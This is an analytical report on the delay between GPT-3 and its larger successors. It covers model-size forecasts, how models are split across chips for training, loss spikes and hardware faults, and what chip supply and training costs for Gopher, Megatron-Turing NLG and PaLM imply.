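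The growth in record model size supports the first side. Turing-NLG came 20 months after GPT-1, and Megatron-Turing NLG came 20 months after Turing-NLG. The record grew 147-fold in the first period and 31-fold in the second. This comparison does not depend on GPT-3's size. Had the earlier rate continued, the record in October 2021 would have been about 2.5 trillion parameters, nearly five times the size of Megatron-Turing NLG. Starting the trend with ELMo, a 94-million-parameter model from early 2018 that also appears on Huang's chart, lowers the expected size to about 1.4 trillion, still more than twice the actual size.

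These figures leave out Gopher, which was still secret in October 2021. Extending the trend from GPT-1 to Turing-NLG gives about 210 billion parameters for December 2020, when DeepMind finished the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The comparison slightly favours Gopher, because it uses Gopher's completion date but the earlier models' announcement dates. Still, it suggests that the largest dense models were growing at the old rate until the end of 2020 and that the slowdown came in 2021.

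The commenters also disagreed about the cause. One blamed chip prices, saying that the cost of computation used to fall tenfold every four years but now took 10 to 16 years to fall that much. Another objected that this change had begun six to eight years earlier, well before the rapid growth of 2018 to 2020, so it was unlikely to explain a sudden slowdown.

### Forecasts of compute and test scores

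Forecasts of training compute were closer to the truth than most forecasts of size. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 forecasts on AI that Metaculus users made in a tournament with cash prizes. Two concerned the largest training run in history. About a year before the first deadline, in January 2022, the median forecast was 4.5 times GPT-3's compute, with a middle 50 percent range of 2.3 to 8.7 times. The actual figure was 3.7 times.

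That result exactly matches the figure a LessWrong commenter calculated for Megatron-Turing NLG from the chips' speed and the time per training step. It is higher than the 2.7 times that the usual approximation gives, probably because the measured speed includes repeated work. Both figures fall within the forecasters' range. People who forecast a range for compute one year ahead did much better than those who made headline predictions about parameters.

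The second deadline was in February 2023. The question resolved at 8.7 times GPT-3's compute, just over half the median forecast of about 16 times made nearly two years earlier. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with an estimated 67 times GPT-3's compute, and announced it a month after the deadline. If that estimate is even roughly right, the forecasters had expected far too little growth. Their upper quartile, which they gave a one in four chance of being exceeded, was 32 times.

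Across the tournament, Prieto found that forecasters overestimated progress in compute and underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Prieto doubts how much can be learned about AI from the compute result, because the category also included questions about supercomputers used mainly for scientific simulations. Forecasts of graphics-card prices were also badly wrong, probably because of the shortages that followed the pandemic. At least one of the apparent overestimates depended on what OpenAI had chosen to announce about GPT-4, which is a further reason for doubt.

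The benchmark result fits what happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent, and in 2021 forecasters on another site, Hypermind, expected the best score to reach 57.1 percent by June 2022. In December 2021, Rae and colleagues reported that Gopher had scored 60.0 percent. DeepMind had finished training Gopher before the forecasters gave their answers.

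## How is a model too large for one chip trained, and what went wrong in practice?

No single chip available in 2020 could hold a model of GPT-3's size while training it, so developers had to split such a model across dozens or hundreds of chips and keep them synchronized. The individual methods for doing this were public before GPT-3, but no public software combined them well at that size, and OpenAI had not released its own. Microsoft published a working combination in September 2020, three and a half months after GPT-3. The lack of software and failures during training could together explain roughly four or five months of the sixteen-month wait for Megatron-Turing NLG. They cannot explain why DeepMind took another year to announce Gopher after finishing its training.

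### What has to fit in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it afterwards, because the chips have to store several numbers for every parameter. In the usual set-up these are:

- the parameter itself, rounded to 2 bytes to make the arithmetic faster
- its gradient, which indicates how to change the parameter to reduce the prediction error (2 bytes)
- a more precise copy of the parameter, because many adjustments are too small to register in the rounded one (4 bytes)
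- two running averages of past gradients, which the standard training method, Adam, uses to set the size of each adjustment (8 bytes)

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, which agrees with the 16 terabytes that Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* gives for a model with a trillion parameters. For GPT-3:

175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor (GPU) with at most 32 gigabytes of memory. Just storing these numbers would take 88 V100s.

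Developers have some choice about what to store. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* counts 20 bytes per parameter, because Microsoft and Nvidia also kept a precise copy of each gradient, for a total of more than 10 terabytes. DeepMind saved memory on Gopher by leaving out the precise copy of the parameters. Rae and colleagues put the parameters and Adam's averages at 2.5 tebibytes, or about 10 bytes per parameter, which was still far more than the 16 gibibytes available to each core of their chips. To keep small adjustments from being lost in rounding, they rounded numbers up or down at random so that the results were right on average. They later found that random rounding did not fully match the results of training with the precise copy.

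The chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass has used them. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed* estimates that a trillion-parameter model produces more than a terabyte of activations from one passage of text.

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that one V100 chip would need about 288 years to train GPT-3, even if the model fit in its memory.

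### Ways of dividing the work

The simplest method is data parallelism. Every chip has a full copy of the model, and each copy processes a different part of the batch, the set of passages the model reads between adjustments. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. They need to exchange gradients only once per batch, which is less communication than the other methods require.

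Data parallelism does not help a large model fit on a chip, however. Microsoft found that ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory above about 1.3 billion parameters. It also cannot use more chips than there are passages in the batch, and GPT-3's batches had about 1,500. A larger batch would keep more chips busy, but beyond some size each additional passage improves the model less.

Under ordinary data parallelism, every chip stores the same optimiser state (the precise copy of the parameters and Adam's two averages), which takes up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter. Sharding removes some of this waste by dividing the state among the chips. Each chip then stores only a small share and needs a little over 4 bytes per parameter, a fourfold saving. Sharding the gradients as well leaves a little over 2 bytes, an eightfold saving. Neither step increases communication. If the parameters are sharded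 too, memory per chip falls in proportion to the number of chips, so a trillion-parameter model would take up 16 gigabytes on each of 1,024 GPUs. But the chips then have to fetch parameters from one another before using them, which Microsoft says increases communication by half.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying by large grids of numbers. Each chip takes some columns of one grid and the matching rows of the next, and computes its part of the answer. The chips then add their parts together, twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and they cannot continue until the addition is done.

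That is a lot of communication. For a layer of GPT-3's width, divided among eight GPUs and processing one passage of 2,048 tokens, Narayanan and colleagues' formula gives:

8 × 2,048 × 12,288 × 7/8 ≈ 176 million numbers per GPU

GPT-3 has 96 such layers. Tensor parallelism therefore works well inside a server, where Nvidia's NVLink connections are very fast, but poorly across the slower links between servers. When Microsoft used Nvidia's Megatron-LM software to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over several servers, each GPU ran at only about 5 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second).

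Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a block of consecutive layers called a stage. Each stage processes some text and passes the result to the next, as on an assembly line. At GPT-3's width, that result is only about 25 million numbers per passage, and neighboring stages exchange it once in each direction instead of at every layer, so slower links are good enough.

The drawback is that the later stages have nothing to do at the start of a batch and the earlier ones wait at the end. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into micro-batches, so that one stage can start on the second micro-batch while the next stage works on the first. With p stages and m micro-batches:

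idle time ÷ useful time = (p − 1) / m

With eight stages and eight micro-batches, each stage would be idle for 7/8 as long as it worked. With 64 micro-batches, the idle time falls to 7/64 of the working time, or 11 percent. Narayanan and colleagues reduced it further by giving each GPU several small blocks of layers. A GPU might have layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. Two blocks per GPU halve the idle time but double the communication between stages. With other improvements to keep that communication from slowing training too much, this schedule raised speed by 10 percent or more.

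All of these methods still leave the activations to be stored. Developers discard most of them and recompute them when needed, as DeepMind did with Gopher. In Microsoft's trillion-parameter example, recomputation reduces the activations for one passage from more than a terabyte to about 20 gigabytes. Even with recomputation, Megatron-Turing NLG would have had to keep 16.9 terabytes of activations for a full batch of 1,920 passages. Processing one passage at a time reduced this to 8.8 gigabytes.

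Each method runs into a different limit, so developers of very large models combine them. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve training speed, even on a cluster with fast connections.

### How Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM were split

| Model | Accelerators | Each layer split over | Pipeline stages | Data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
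| Gopher | 4,096 TPUv3 chips | not published | 4 | within each pod |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2,240 to 3,360 A100 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 35 | 8 to 12 copies |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPUv4 chips | 12 chips | none | 512-way |

DeepMind trained Gopher on TPUs, chips that Google designs for its own use. Google installs them in pods, which held up to 1,024 chips in the generation DeepMind used. Connections within a pod are fast enough that data and tensor parallelism added only about 10 percent to Gopher's training time. DeepMind used four pods connected by a slower network, so it made each pod one stage of a pipeline.

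Rae and colleagues found that the main multiplications took 51 percent of the chips' time, recomputation 17 percent, pipelining 9 percent and tensor parallelism 7 percent. Recomputation took a third as long as the main multiplications, as expected. These shares apply to the later part of training, after DeepMind had doubled the batch size. Before that, pipelining's share was about twice as large.

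Recomputation took 17 percent of Gopher's 920-hour training run, or less than a week, though Rae and colleagues call it "an immense tax". More memory or better software would have made Gopher cheaper to train, but it would not have appeared much sooner.

Microsoft and Nvidia used all three kinds of parallelism for Megatron-Turing NLG. Each copy of the model occupied 280 A100 GPUs, Nvidia's successor to the V100. The GPUs were in 35 servers that formed a pipeline. Each server held three of the model's 105 layers, and its eight GPUs split each layer between them. Data parallelism added more copies of the model. Each GPU ran at 126 teraFLOP/s with 280 servers, 121 with 350, and 113 with 420.

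The idle-time formula explains much of this decline. With 280 servers, eight copies of the model each processed 240 of the 1,920 passages in a batch. If every micro-batch was a single passage, the idle time was 34/240, or 14 percent of the useful time. With 420 servers, twelve copies each processed 160 passages, and the idle time rose to 21 percent. That increase accounts for more than half of the 10 percent drop in speed. The additional servers still shortened the training run, but less than proportionally.

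Google avoided this idle time by training PaLM without a pipeline. According to *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a literature review, Google used two newer-generation pods of 3,072 chips each. It split every layer over 12 chips and used 256-way data parallelism within each pod, then divided the batch between the two pods. Twelve chips alone could not have held the model, because each would have needed 720 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. Google must therefore also have sharded the training state among the data-parallel groups.

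Megatron-Turing NLG used 35 pipeline stages and PaLM used none, although the two models are almost the same size. The right way to divide a model among chips evidently depends on the cluster as well as the model, so if OpenAI had published its software, it would have been less useful to Google than to companies with Nvidia GPUs.

### When the software became public

Most of the ideas are older than GPT-3. *GPipe* (November 2018) described pipeline parallelism together with recomputation. Nvidia published the first version of Megatron-LM, which used tensor parallelism, in 2019. Microsoft announced its free software library DeepSpeed on 13 February 2020 (DeepSpeed, 2020). That version could shard only the optimiser state, and Microsoft said it supported models of up to 100 billion parameters. In May 2020, the same month as GPT-3, Microsoft released an update that it said could handle 200 billion.

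On 10 September 2020, Microsoft released a version of DeepSpeed that combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. Its engineers showed that 800 V100s could run training steps for a trillion-parameter model. They also tried ten arrangements on a 180-billion-parameter model, about the size of GPT-3. Arrangements without data parallelism were slow, and the one without tensor parallelism ran out of memory. The best combination of all three reached 49 teraFLOP/s per GPU, over 40 percent of the hardware's peak. In February, Microsoft had measured about a tenth of that speed for Megatron-LM alone across several servers, on a model less than a quarter the size.

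To convert such speeds into training times, Narayanan and colleagues use:

training time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters / (number of GPUs × speed per GPU)

The 8 is the usual 6 operations plus 2 for recomputation. At 49 teraFLOP/s each, 800 V100s would take about four months to train GPT-3. A company with three times as many could have done it in six weeks if each chip had kept the same speed.

Narayanan and colleagues at Nvidia, Microsoft and Stanford University published their own combination in April 2021 and released the code as part of Megatron-LM. They tested ten models, from 1.7 billion parameters on 32 A100s to a trillion on 3,072. The speed per GPU rose from 137 to 163 teraFLOP/s as the models and the cluster grew, because larger multiplications make better use of each chip. They estimated that 1,024 A100s could train GPT-3 in 34 days, and that 3,072 could train the trillion-parameter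 model on 450 billion tokens in 84 days.

They also compared their method with sharding everything without tensor or pipeline parallelism. On 384 GPUs, the two methods were almost equally fast for a model of GPT-3's size. On 1,536 GPUs, their method would have taken 23 days to process 300 billion tokens, while sharding alone would have taken 74 because it spent so much time moving parameters between servers. They note that combining sharding with tensor parallelism might have helped. Sharding was easier to use, but at this scale it wasted most of the additional chips' computing capacity.

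One of the ten test models had 530 billion parameters in 105 layers with a width of 20,480. Each layer was split over 8 GPUs, and the layers were divided into 35 pipeline stages. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced six months later, had exactly this design. The test model ran at 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU, compared with the 113 to 126 reported for Megatron-Turing NLG. The test used a larger batch, which reduces idle time, and the two systems used different pipeline software. Narayanan and colleagues timed only training steps, so their test did not show whether the model would learn properly over many weeks.

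Meta and AI21 Labs later built on Megatron-LM as well. DeepMind and Google had their own software for TPUs, and Huawei used its own for PanGu-α, so Nvidia's and Microsoft's releases made little direct difference to them.

### Jumps in training loss

The training loss should fall fairly smoothly as a model learns. In large models it sometimes jumps, and it may then recover within a few steps or stay high and ruin the run. Developers guard against this by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its optimiser state.

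PaLM's loss jumped about 20 times, according to *COPUS* (2026). Each time, Google went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the data that seemed to have caused it. This took little extra computation. If PaLM's batches were no larger than Gopher's 6 million tokens, training on 780 billion tokens took at least 130,000 steps, so repeating 100 steps 20 times added at most about 1.5 percent. Having somebody notice each jump and decide what to do was probably the larger burden.

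Skipping data may remove a jump in the loss without fixing its cause. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports an experiment that skipped every batch with an unusually high loss and restored the optimiser to its earlier state, but the jumps came back later in training. This suggests that the model and its optimiser state had become unstable, and that the skipped batches only exposed the problem. Google's approach was still good enough to finish training PaLM. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a similar approach for the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model, whose developers went back to the last checkpoint before a jump and skipped a billion tokens.

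Microsoft and Nvidia chose settings for Megatron-Turing NLG to try to prevent instability. They found that the model failed to learn if its initial random numbers varied too widely, and they reduced jumps by giving less weight to older steps in one of Adam's running averages. They also had to choose the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. OpenAI had kept its software private, but its paper listed the learning rates for GPT-3's eight sizes. Microsoft and Nvidia avoided some expensive guesswork by plotting those rates and extending the line to 530 billion parameters.

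Meta had more trouble with OPT-175B, which it built to match GPT-3 and share with researchers. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the loss diverged, the team could usually rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which they did repeatedly. They also tried replacing Adam with a simpler method, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Their planned peak learning rate was three times Gopher's, which may partly explain these problems, although Gopher was larger and larger models generally need lower rates.

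Developers have never eliminated these jumps. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports them throughout the training of a 375-billion-parameter model, with almost no warning until the last ten steps before each one. Developers have still trained far more demanding models than GPT-3, so the jumps probably delayed GPT-3's successors but did not prevent any of them.

### Hardware faults

The more chips a run uses, the more often one of them breaks. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives the example of a GPU that fails once every 50,000 hours, or about six years. A cluster of 1,000 such GPUs would have a failure about every two days. In most of the arrangements described above, one broken GPU stops the whole run, because the others need its results.

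Meta had much more trouble than this example suggests when it trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s. Over about two months, hardware faults forced at least 35 manual restarts, in which engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. They replaced over 100 servers in all, in a cluster that would have had only about 124 if each held eight GPUs.

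Meta published the engineers' 114-page logbook, so the lost time can be estimated. The run began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022, but at the speed Meta reported, the computation should have taken only about 33 days. The reference page *OPT-175B* calculates that the run was productive for 52 to 59 percent of the time, which means Meta lost between 3.5 and 4.5 weeks. Some of that was downtime, and some must have been training that Meta threw away when it went back to earlier checkpoints.

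Other developers seem to have had fewer faults per GPU. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one or two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size, and 466 interruptions in 54 days on the 16,384 GPUs that trained Meta's later Llama 3. Both rates are roughly 0.5 a day per thousand GPUs, whereas Meta restarted OPT-175B about 1.7 times a day per thousand GPUs. The counts are not strictly comparable, since an interruption need not be a broken GPU, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the OPT-175B run was unlucky or badly supplied, and not typical of 2021.

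Finding the faulty part can take longer than replacing it. The Falcon developers traced most of their failures to damaged memory in A100 GPUs, which sometimes produced meaningless results without reporting an error. They began testing every GPU with large multiplications each time they started training. Automatic restarts also help, but they are still far from reliable. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the company Lablup on a cluster of 504 GPUs, found that a third of automatic restart sequences succeeded, compared with an eighth of manual recoveries. There were only 12 automatic sequences, so these rates are only rough.

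### How many months could this explain?

Any software work that held DeepMind up took less than six months, because the company began training Gopher in November 2020, between five and six months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. DeepMind presumably spent some of that time on other preparations, such as collecting text. Pipelining, which it used across four pods, was also a well-known method by then.

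The case for a software delay is stronger for companies that used Nvidia GPUs. Until 10 September 2020, no public tool for those chips had been shown to run a model larger than GPT-3 at a good speed. A company with enough skilled engineers could have written its own, as OpenAI had done, so three and a half months is best seen as the delay for companies that waited for a public tool.

A training run as efficient as Megatron-Turing NLG's did not have to wait for the faster code that Narayanan and colleagues released in April 2021. Megatron-Turing NLG ran at 36 to 40 percent of its GPUs' peak speed, slightly less than the share Microsoft had reached in its September 2020 test. The later improvements were useful, but this is a reason not to measure the delay to April 2021, which would make it nearly eleven months.

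A better objection is that completing a run is much harder than timing a few training steps. Microsoft and Nvidia still had to find settings that kept the model stable, and hardware faults would have delayed them too. Meta's logbook suggests that these problems could add about a month, in what looks like a bad case. Adding that to the three and a half months gives the estimate of four or five months for Megatron-Turing NLG. Settings for a model three times GPT-3's size may have been harder to find, so the run could plausibly have taken six months, though ten would be surprising.

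Meta's project also provides a check on the whole estimate. It took about eleven weeks from the start of preparations to the end of training, including the restarts. If a company had begun a similar project when Microsoft released its software in September 2020, it would have finished around the end of November, six months after GPT-3. That is somewhat optimistic, because Meta had newer GPUs, better software and another year of published experience to draw on, but it is close to the seven months DeepMind actually took.

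Smaller groups had a harder time because they had to adapt tools written for other people's clusters. Sid Black, who helped build a 20-billion-parameter model at the volunteer research group EleutherAI, was glad to have Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed and called Megatron-LM "really fast", but found both frustrating and slow to work with. Lack of expertise could easily have added several more months for such groups. But EleutherAI's model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size, and the group relied on donated computing, so better software alone would not have let it overtake OpenAI.

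## How far did chips and money set the pace?

By the end of 2020, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia each had enough chips to train a model three times the size of GPT-3 in less than ten weeks. The final training run would have cost at most tens of millions of dollars, little for companies of that size. Chips and money therefore explain only a small part of the wait for Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG. They mattered much more to startups and volunteers, and to anyone who wanted ten times GPT-3's compute instead of two or three times.

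### How long a training run takes

The length of a run depends on four numbers:

length of run = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of it that training actually achieves. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, list the numbers for GPT-3. OpenAI used 10,000 V100s with a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s each, and they ran at 24.6 teraFLOP/s, or just under 20 percent of the peak. This gives:

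3.14 × 10²³ / (10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.28 million seconds, or 14.8 days

Patterson and colleagues also give 14.8 days, but this doesn't confirm the result, because they probably did the same calculation. OpenAI measured the speed and the total computation for them, but apparently not the duration. If OpenAI used only half of the chips at a time, the run took about a month.

For Gopher, DeepMind did report the duration, so the formula can give the utilisation instead. Rae and colleagues used 4,096 TPUv3 chips, which have a peak of 123 teraFLOP/s, for 920 hours:

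5.0 × 10²³ / (4,096 × 123 × 10¹² × 3.3 million seconds) ≈ 30 percent

Counting the repeated forward passes would raise this to 38 percent. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports 57.8 percent for PaLM on 6,144 TPUv4 chips, which also includes recomputation. If Google recomputed the whole forward pass, two of every eight operations were repeats, and excluding them gives a comparable figure of about 43 percent. The figure would be somewhat higher if Google recomputed less.

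PaLM's final run should have taken 40 days at 43 percent utilisation. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), an account of the chip by its designers at Google, reports that it took 50. Useful utilisation averaged only about 35 percent over those 50 days, so the published figure probably describes the speed of the training steps and leaves out interruptions and slower stretches.

| Model | Chips | Combined peak speed (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | Utilisation without recomputation | Length of final run |
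|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10,000 V100s | 1.25 | 20% | 15 days |
| Gopher | 4,096 TPUv3s | 0.50 | 30% | 38 days |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2,240 to 3,360 A100s | 0.70 to 1.05 | 27 to 30% | 35 to 48 days |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPUv4s | 1.69 | about 43% | 50 days |

The figures for Megatron-Turing NLG follow from the step times in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*.

DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia did not need a more powerful machine than OpenAI's to train a larger model. DeepMind's cluster had only 40 percent of the peak speed of the one that trained GPT-3, but DeepMind used it for more than twice as long. Among the largest training runs listed by Epoch AI, none used more chips than GPT-3 until GPT-4, with about 25,000. (The list gives 4,480 for Megatron-Turing NLG, but that is every GPU in Nvidia's cluster, and the developers reported speeds for only half to three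 quarters of them.)

A training run of five to seven weeks accounts for at most a tenth of the sixteen months between GPT-3 and the announcement of Megatron-Turing NLG. Developers also need chips for experiments and failed attempts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run. If Megatron-Turing NLG needed four times as much, and Microsoft and Nvidia did all of it on 2,240 GPUs, the work would have taken a little over six months, leaving about ten months of the wait unexplained.

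### Why utilisation rose

OpenAI published little about its software or its cluster, so outsiders can't say exactly why GPT-3's training reached only 20 percent of its chips' peak speed. The four Google models that Patterson and colleagues examined ran at 28 to 39 percent of the TPUv3's peak, so 20 percent was low even for the time.

Some of the later improvement came from better ways of splitting the model across chips. Jouppi and colleagues showed how much this matters by having a program search for the best way to connect 512 TPUv4 chips and divide the work among them. The setup it chose for one language model was 2.3 times as fast as a novice's, and the one it chose for GPT-3's design was 20 percent faster than an expert's.

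Google also changed the model itself. In GPT-3, each layer finishes its attention step before starting its feedforward step, which processes each token separately. PaLM does both steps at the same time. Narang and Chowdhery credit this change and the way Google split the model for PaLM's high utilisation.

Another improvement was to recompute fewer intermediate results. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, found that repeating the whole forward pass added 30 to 40 percent to training time. Part of the attention step produces very large results with little arithmetic. Discarding and recomputing only those would save 70 percent of the memory for GPT-3's intermediate results and add just 2.7 percent to the computation.

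Korthikanti and colleagues at Nvidia combined this with a second method, which divides up some results that every GPU in a server had previously stored in full. On 2,240 A100s, the two methods raised useful utilisation from 42 to 54 percent for a model of Megatron-Turing NLG's size. Even the 42 percent was much higher than the 30 percent or less of the real Megatron-Turing NLG run, probably because they used a more efficient pipeline. They published in May 2022, too late to help Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG or PaLM.

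All this saved more money than time. Doubling GPT-3's utilisation would have shortened its final run by about a week. By 2024, when *MegaScale* studied training on more than 10,000 GPUs, Nvidia's public software could train a model of GPT-3's size in eight days on 3,072 GPUs, at 49 percent of their peak speed. These GPUs had the same peak speed as the A100s of 2020, so the improvement since then came mostly from software.

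### The chips that arrived after GPT-3

Nvidia's A100 has a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, 2.5 times the V100's. It first came with 40 gigabytes of memory and later with 80, compared with at most 32 on the V100. Training GPT-3 requires 2.8 terabytes, which 35 of the 80-gigabyte A100s could hold, compared with 88 of the 32-gigabyte V100s.

The improvement in practice was even larger. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s would take 34 days. That implies about 105 teraFLOP/s of useful work per chip, more than four times what OpenAI got from each V100. At that rate, about 2,300 A100s could have replaced OpenAI's 10,000 V100s.

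By the middle of 2020, Nvidia had almost that many in a single supercomputer, Selene, which it later used for Megatron-Turing NLG. Nvidia received the first A100s within days of the start of the pandemic and had to have Selene running in a few weeks, although assembling and testing such a machine usually takes dozens of engineers a few months. Houston, one of Nvidia's chief architects, says in the talk *DGX A100 SuperPOD* that the company built it in three weeks, with 2,240 GPUs in 280 servers. Nvidia doubled it to 560 servers during 2020, according to the company's *Role of the New Machine*. In November, the upgraded machine ranked fifth in the world on TOP500's twice-yearly list of supercomputers (*Highlights*, 2020).

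Selene originally had 2,240 GPUs, the smallest number for which Microsoft and Nvidia reported Megatron-Turing NLG's training speed. At that speed, the final run would have taken 48 days, so more than a year before the model was announced, Selene was already fast enough to train it.

Memory may have been a problem, however. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG occupied 280 GPUs, and at 20 bytes per parameter each GPU had to store about 38 gigabytes before any intermediate results. A 40-gigabyte A100 would have had almost no room left, and Nvidia announced the 80-gigabyte version only in November 2020. Microsoft and Nvidia could have spread each copy over more GPUs, but the arrangement they used was probably impossible until about the end of the year. This could account for a few months of the wait, though those months overlap with the time when the software was not ready.

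Smaller companies bought A100 clusters too. Nvidia's *Take the A100 Train* describes one with 140 servers, or 1,120 GPUs, which NAVER and the Japanese messaging company LINE used for language models. At the speed Narayanan and colleagues estimated, the cluster could have trained GPT-3 in about a month and a model that needed as much compute as Gopher in seven weeks.

Google's new chip, the TPUv4, has a peak speed of 275 teraFLOP/s, 2.2 times the TPUv3's, but no more memory. The bigger gain came from connecting 4,096 chips in one machine instead of 1,024. Together, these changes made the whole machine nearly ten times as fast. The new machines were also quicker to bring into use. Google couldn't use a TPUv3 machine until all 1,024 chips and their cables were installed and tested, so one late component delayed the whole machine. With the TPUv4, Google could start using each block of 64 chips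 as soon as it was ready.

Jouppi and colleagues write that Google first put TPUv4s into regular use in 2020, but Patterson and colleagues wrote in April 2021 that Google was still installing many of them. Designing, building and installing a new AI supercomputer takes two years or more, and Google had begun designing the TPUv4 supercomputer two years before OpenAI published GPT-3. No company could have designed a chip in response to GPT-3 and had it running by October 2021, so GPT-3's successors were trained on chips that were already in use or being prepared when it was published.

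The best evidence that chips held Google back comes from Jouppi and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that the company had too few TPUv3s to train large language models in a reasonable time. They also wrote that the fixed connections between those chips made it hard to split such models efficiently. But DeepMind had trained Gopher on TPUv3s in 38 days, and by 2023 a large model at Google meant something like PaLM, which took five times as much compute as Gopher.

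### What the machines of 2020 could have trained

The table shows how long the final run would have taken, in days unless marked otherwise, for five amounts of compute on four machines that existed in 2020. It assumes each machine could hold the model and would keep the speed it reached on the model named in the heading. The first machine is one TPUv3 pod, on which Google trained the chatbot Meena for 30 days in December 2019.

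| Compute of | 1,024 TPUv3s (Meena) | 4,096 TPUv3s (Gopher) | 2,240 A100s (Megatron-Turing NLG) | 10,000 V100s (GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 84 | 24 | 18 | 15 |
| Gopher | 135 | 38 | 28 | 24 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 229 | 65 | 48 | 40 |
| PaLM | 675 | 192 | 141 | 119 |
| GPT-4 (estimated) | 15 years | 4.4 years | 3.2 years | 2.7 years |

Google had enough chips in a single pod to start training a model with Gopher's compute on the day OpenAI published GPT-3 and finish in October 2020. However, it would have needed the software and training text ready in advance, which is unrealistic. With any of the three larger machines, a developer could have matched Megatron-Turing NLG's compute in six to nine weeks.

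Training PaLM would have taken four to six months even on those three machines. That was possible, but it would have tied up one of the world's most powerful clusters for a single run with a high risk of faults. GPT-4 would have taken about three years or more, so nobody could have trained it without many more chips, better ones, or both. The chips available in 2020 were enough to reach 1.5 or 2 times GPT-3's size, but not ten times its compute. The wait of more than two years for GPT-4 to finish training therefore depended heavily on new hardware.

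### What the runs cost

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, compares the costs of GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B. Its cost ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| Computing including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
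| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Within two years, the final run was about seven times cheaper. Rethink Priorities attributes part of the fall to the A100, which it says can be up to six times as efficient as the V100. Newer chips and software together reduced chip-hours by a smaller factor, about 4.5. OpenAI's run took about 3.6 million V100-hours, and Meta's should have taken about 0.8 million A100-hours without interruptions. The rest of the fall must come from a lower estimated price per chip-hour, which could reflect OpenAI's and Meta's particular deals rather than a general fall in prices.

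By these estimates, Megatron-Turing NLG's final run, which used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, would have cost about $33 million at GPT-3's cost per operation and about $5 million at OPT-175B's. Microsoft and Nvidia used A100s, so the lower figure is probably closer. If so, they trained a model three times the size of GPT-3 for less than OpenAI spent on GPT-3.

Electricity was a minor expense. Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3's consumption at 1,287 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $130,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

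The cost of the chips depends on whether the developer rents them, already owns them or has to buy them. Cottier and colleagues mainly use amortised cost, which counts only the value the chips lose during the training run. They assume chips lose value at a steady rate of about 32 percent a year, so a chip worth $10,000 at the start of a one-month run adds about $270 to the cost. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. Buying the hardware costs 10 to 100 times as much as the amortised figure. For GPT-4, the most expensive model they examined, they estimate $40 million in amortised hardware and energy but $800 million to buy the hardware.

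"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates that the amortised cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs calculated from rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year. At 2.4 times a year, spending would have more than tripled in the sixteen months between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG. That would have been enough to pay for the larger model's compute, 2.7 times GPT-3's, even if chips had not improved. The trend comes from 41 models whose costs vary widely around it, so it is only a rough guide to what one company would have spent on one model.

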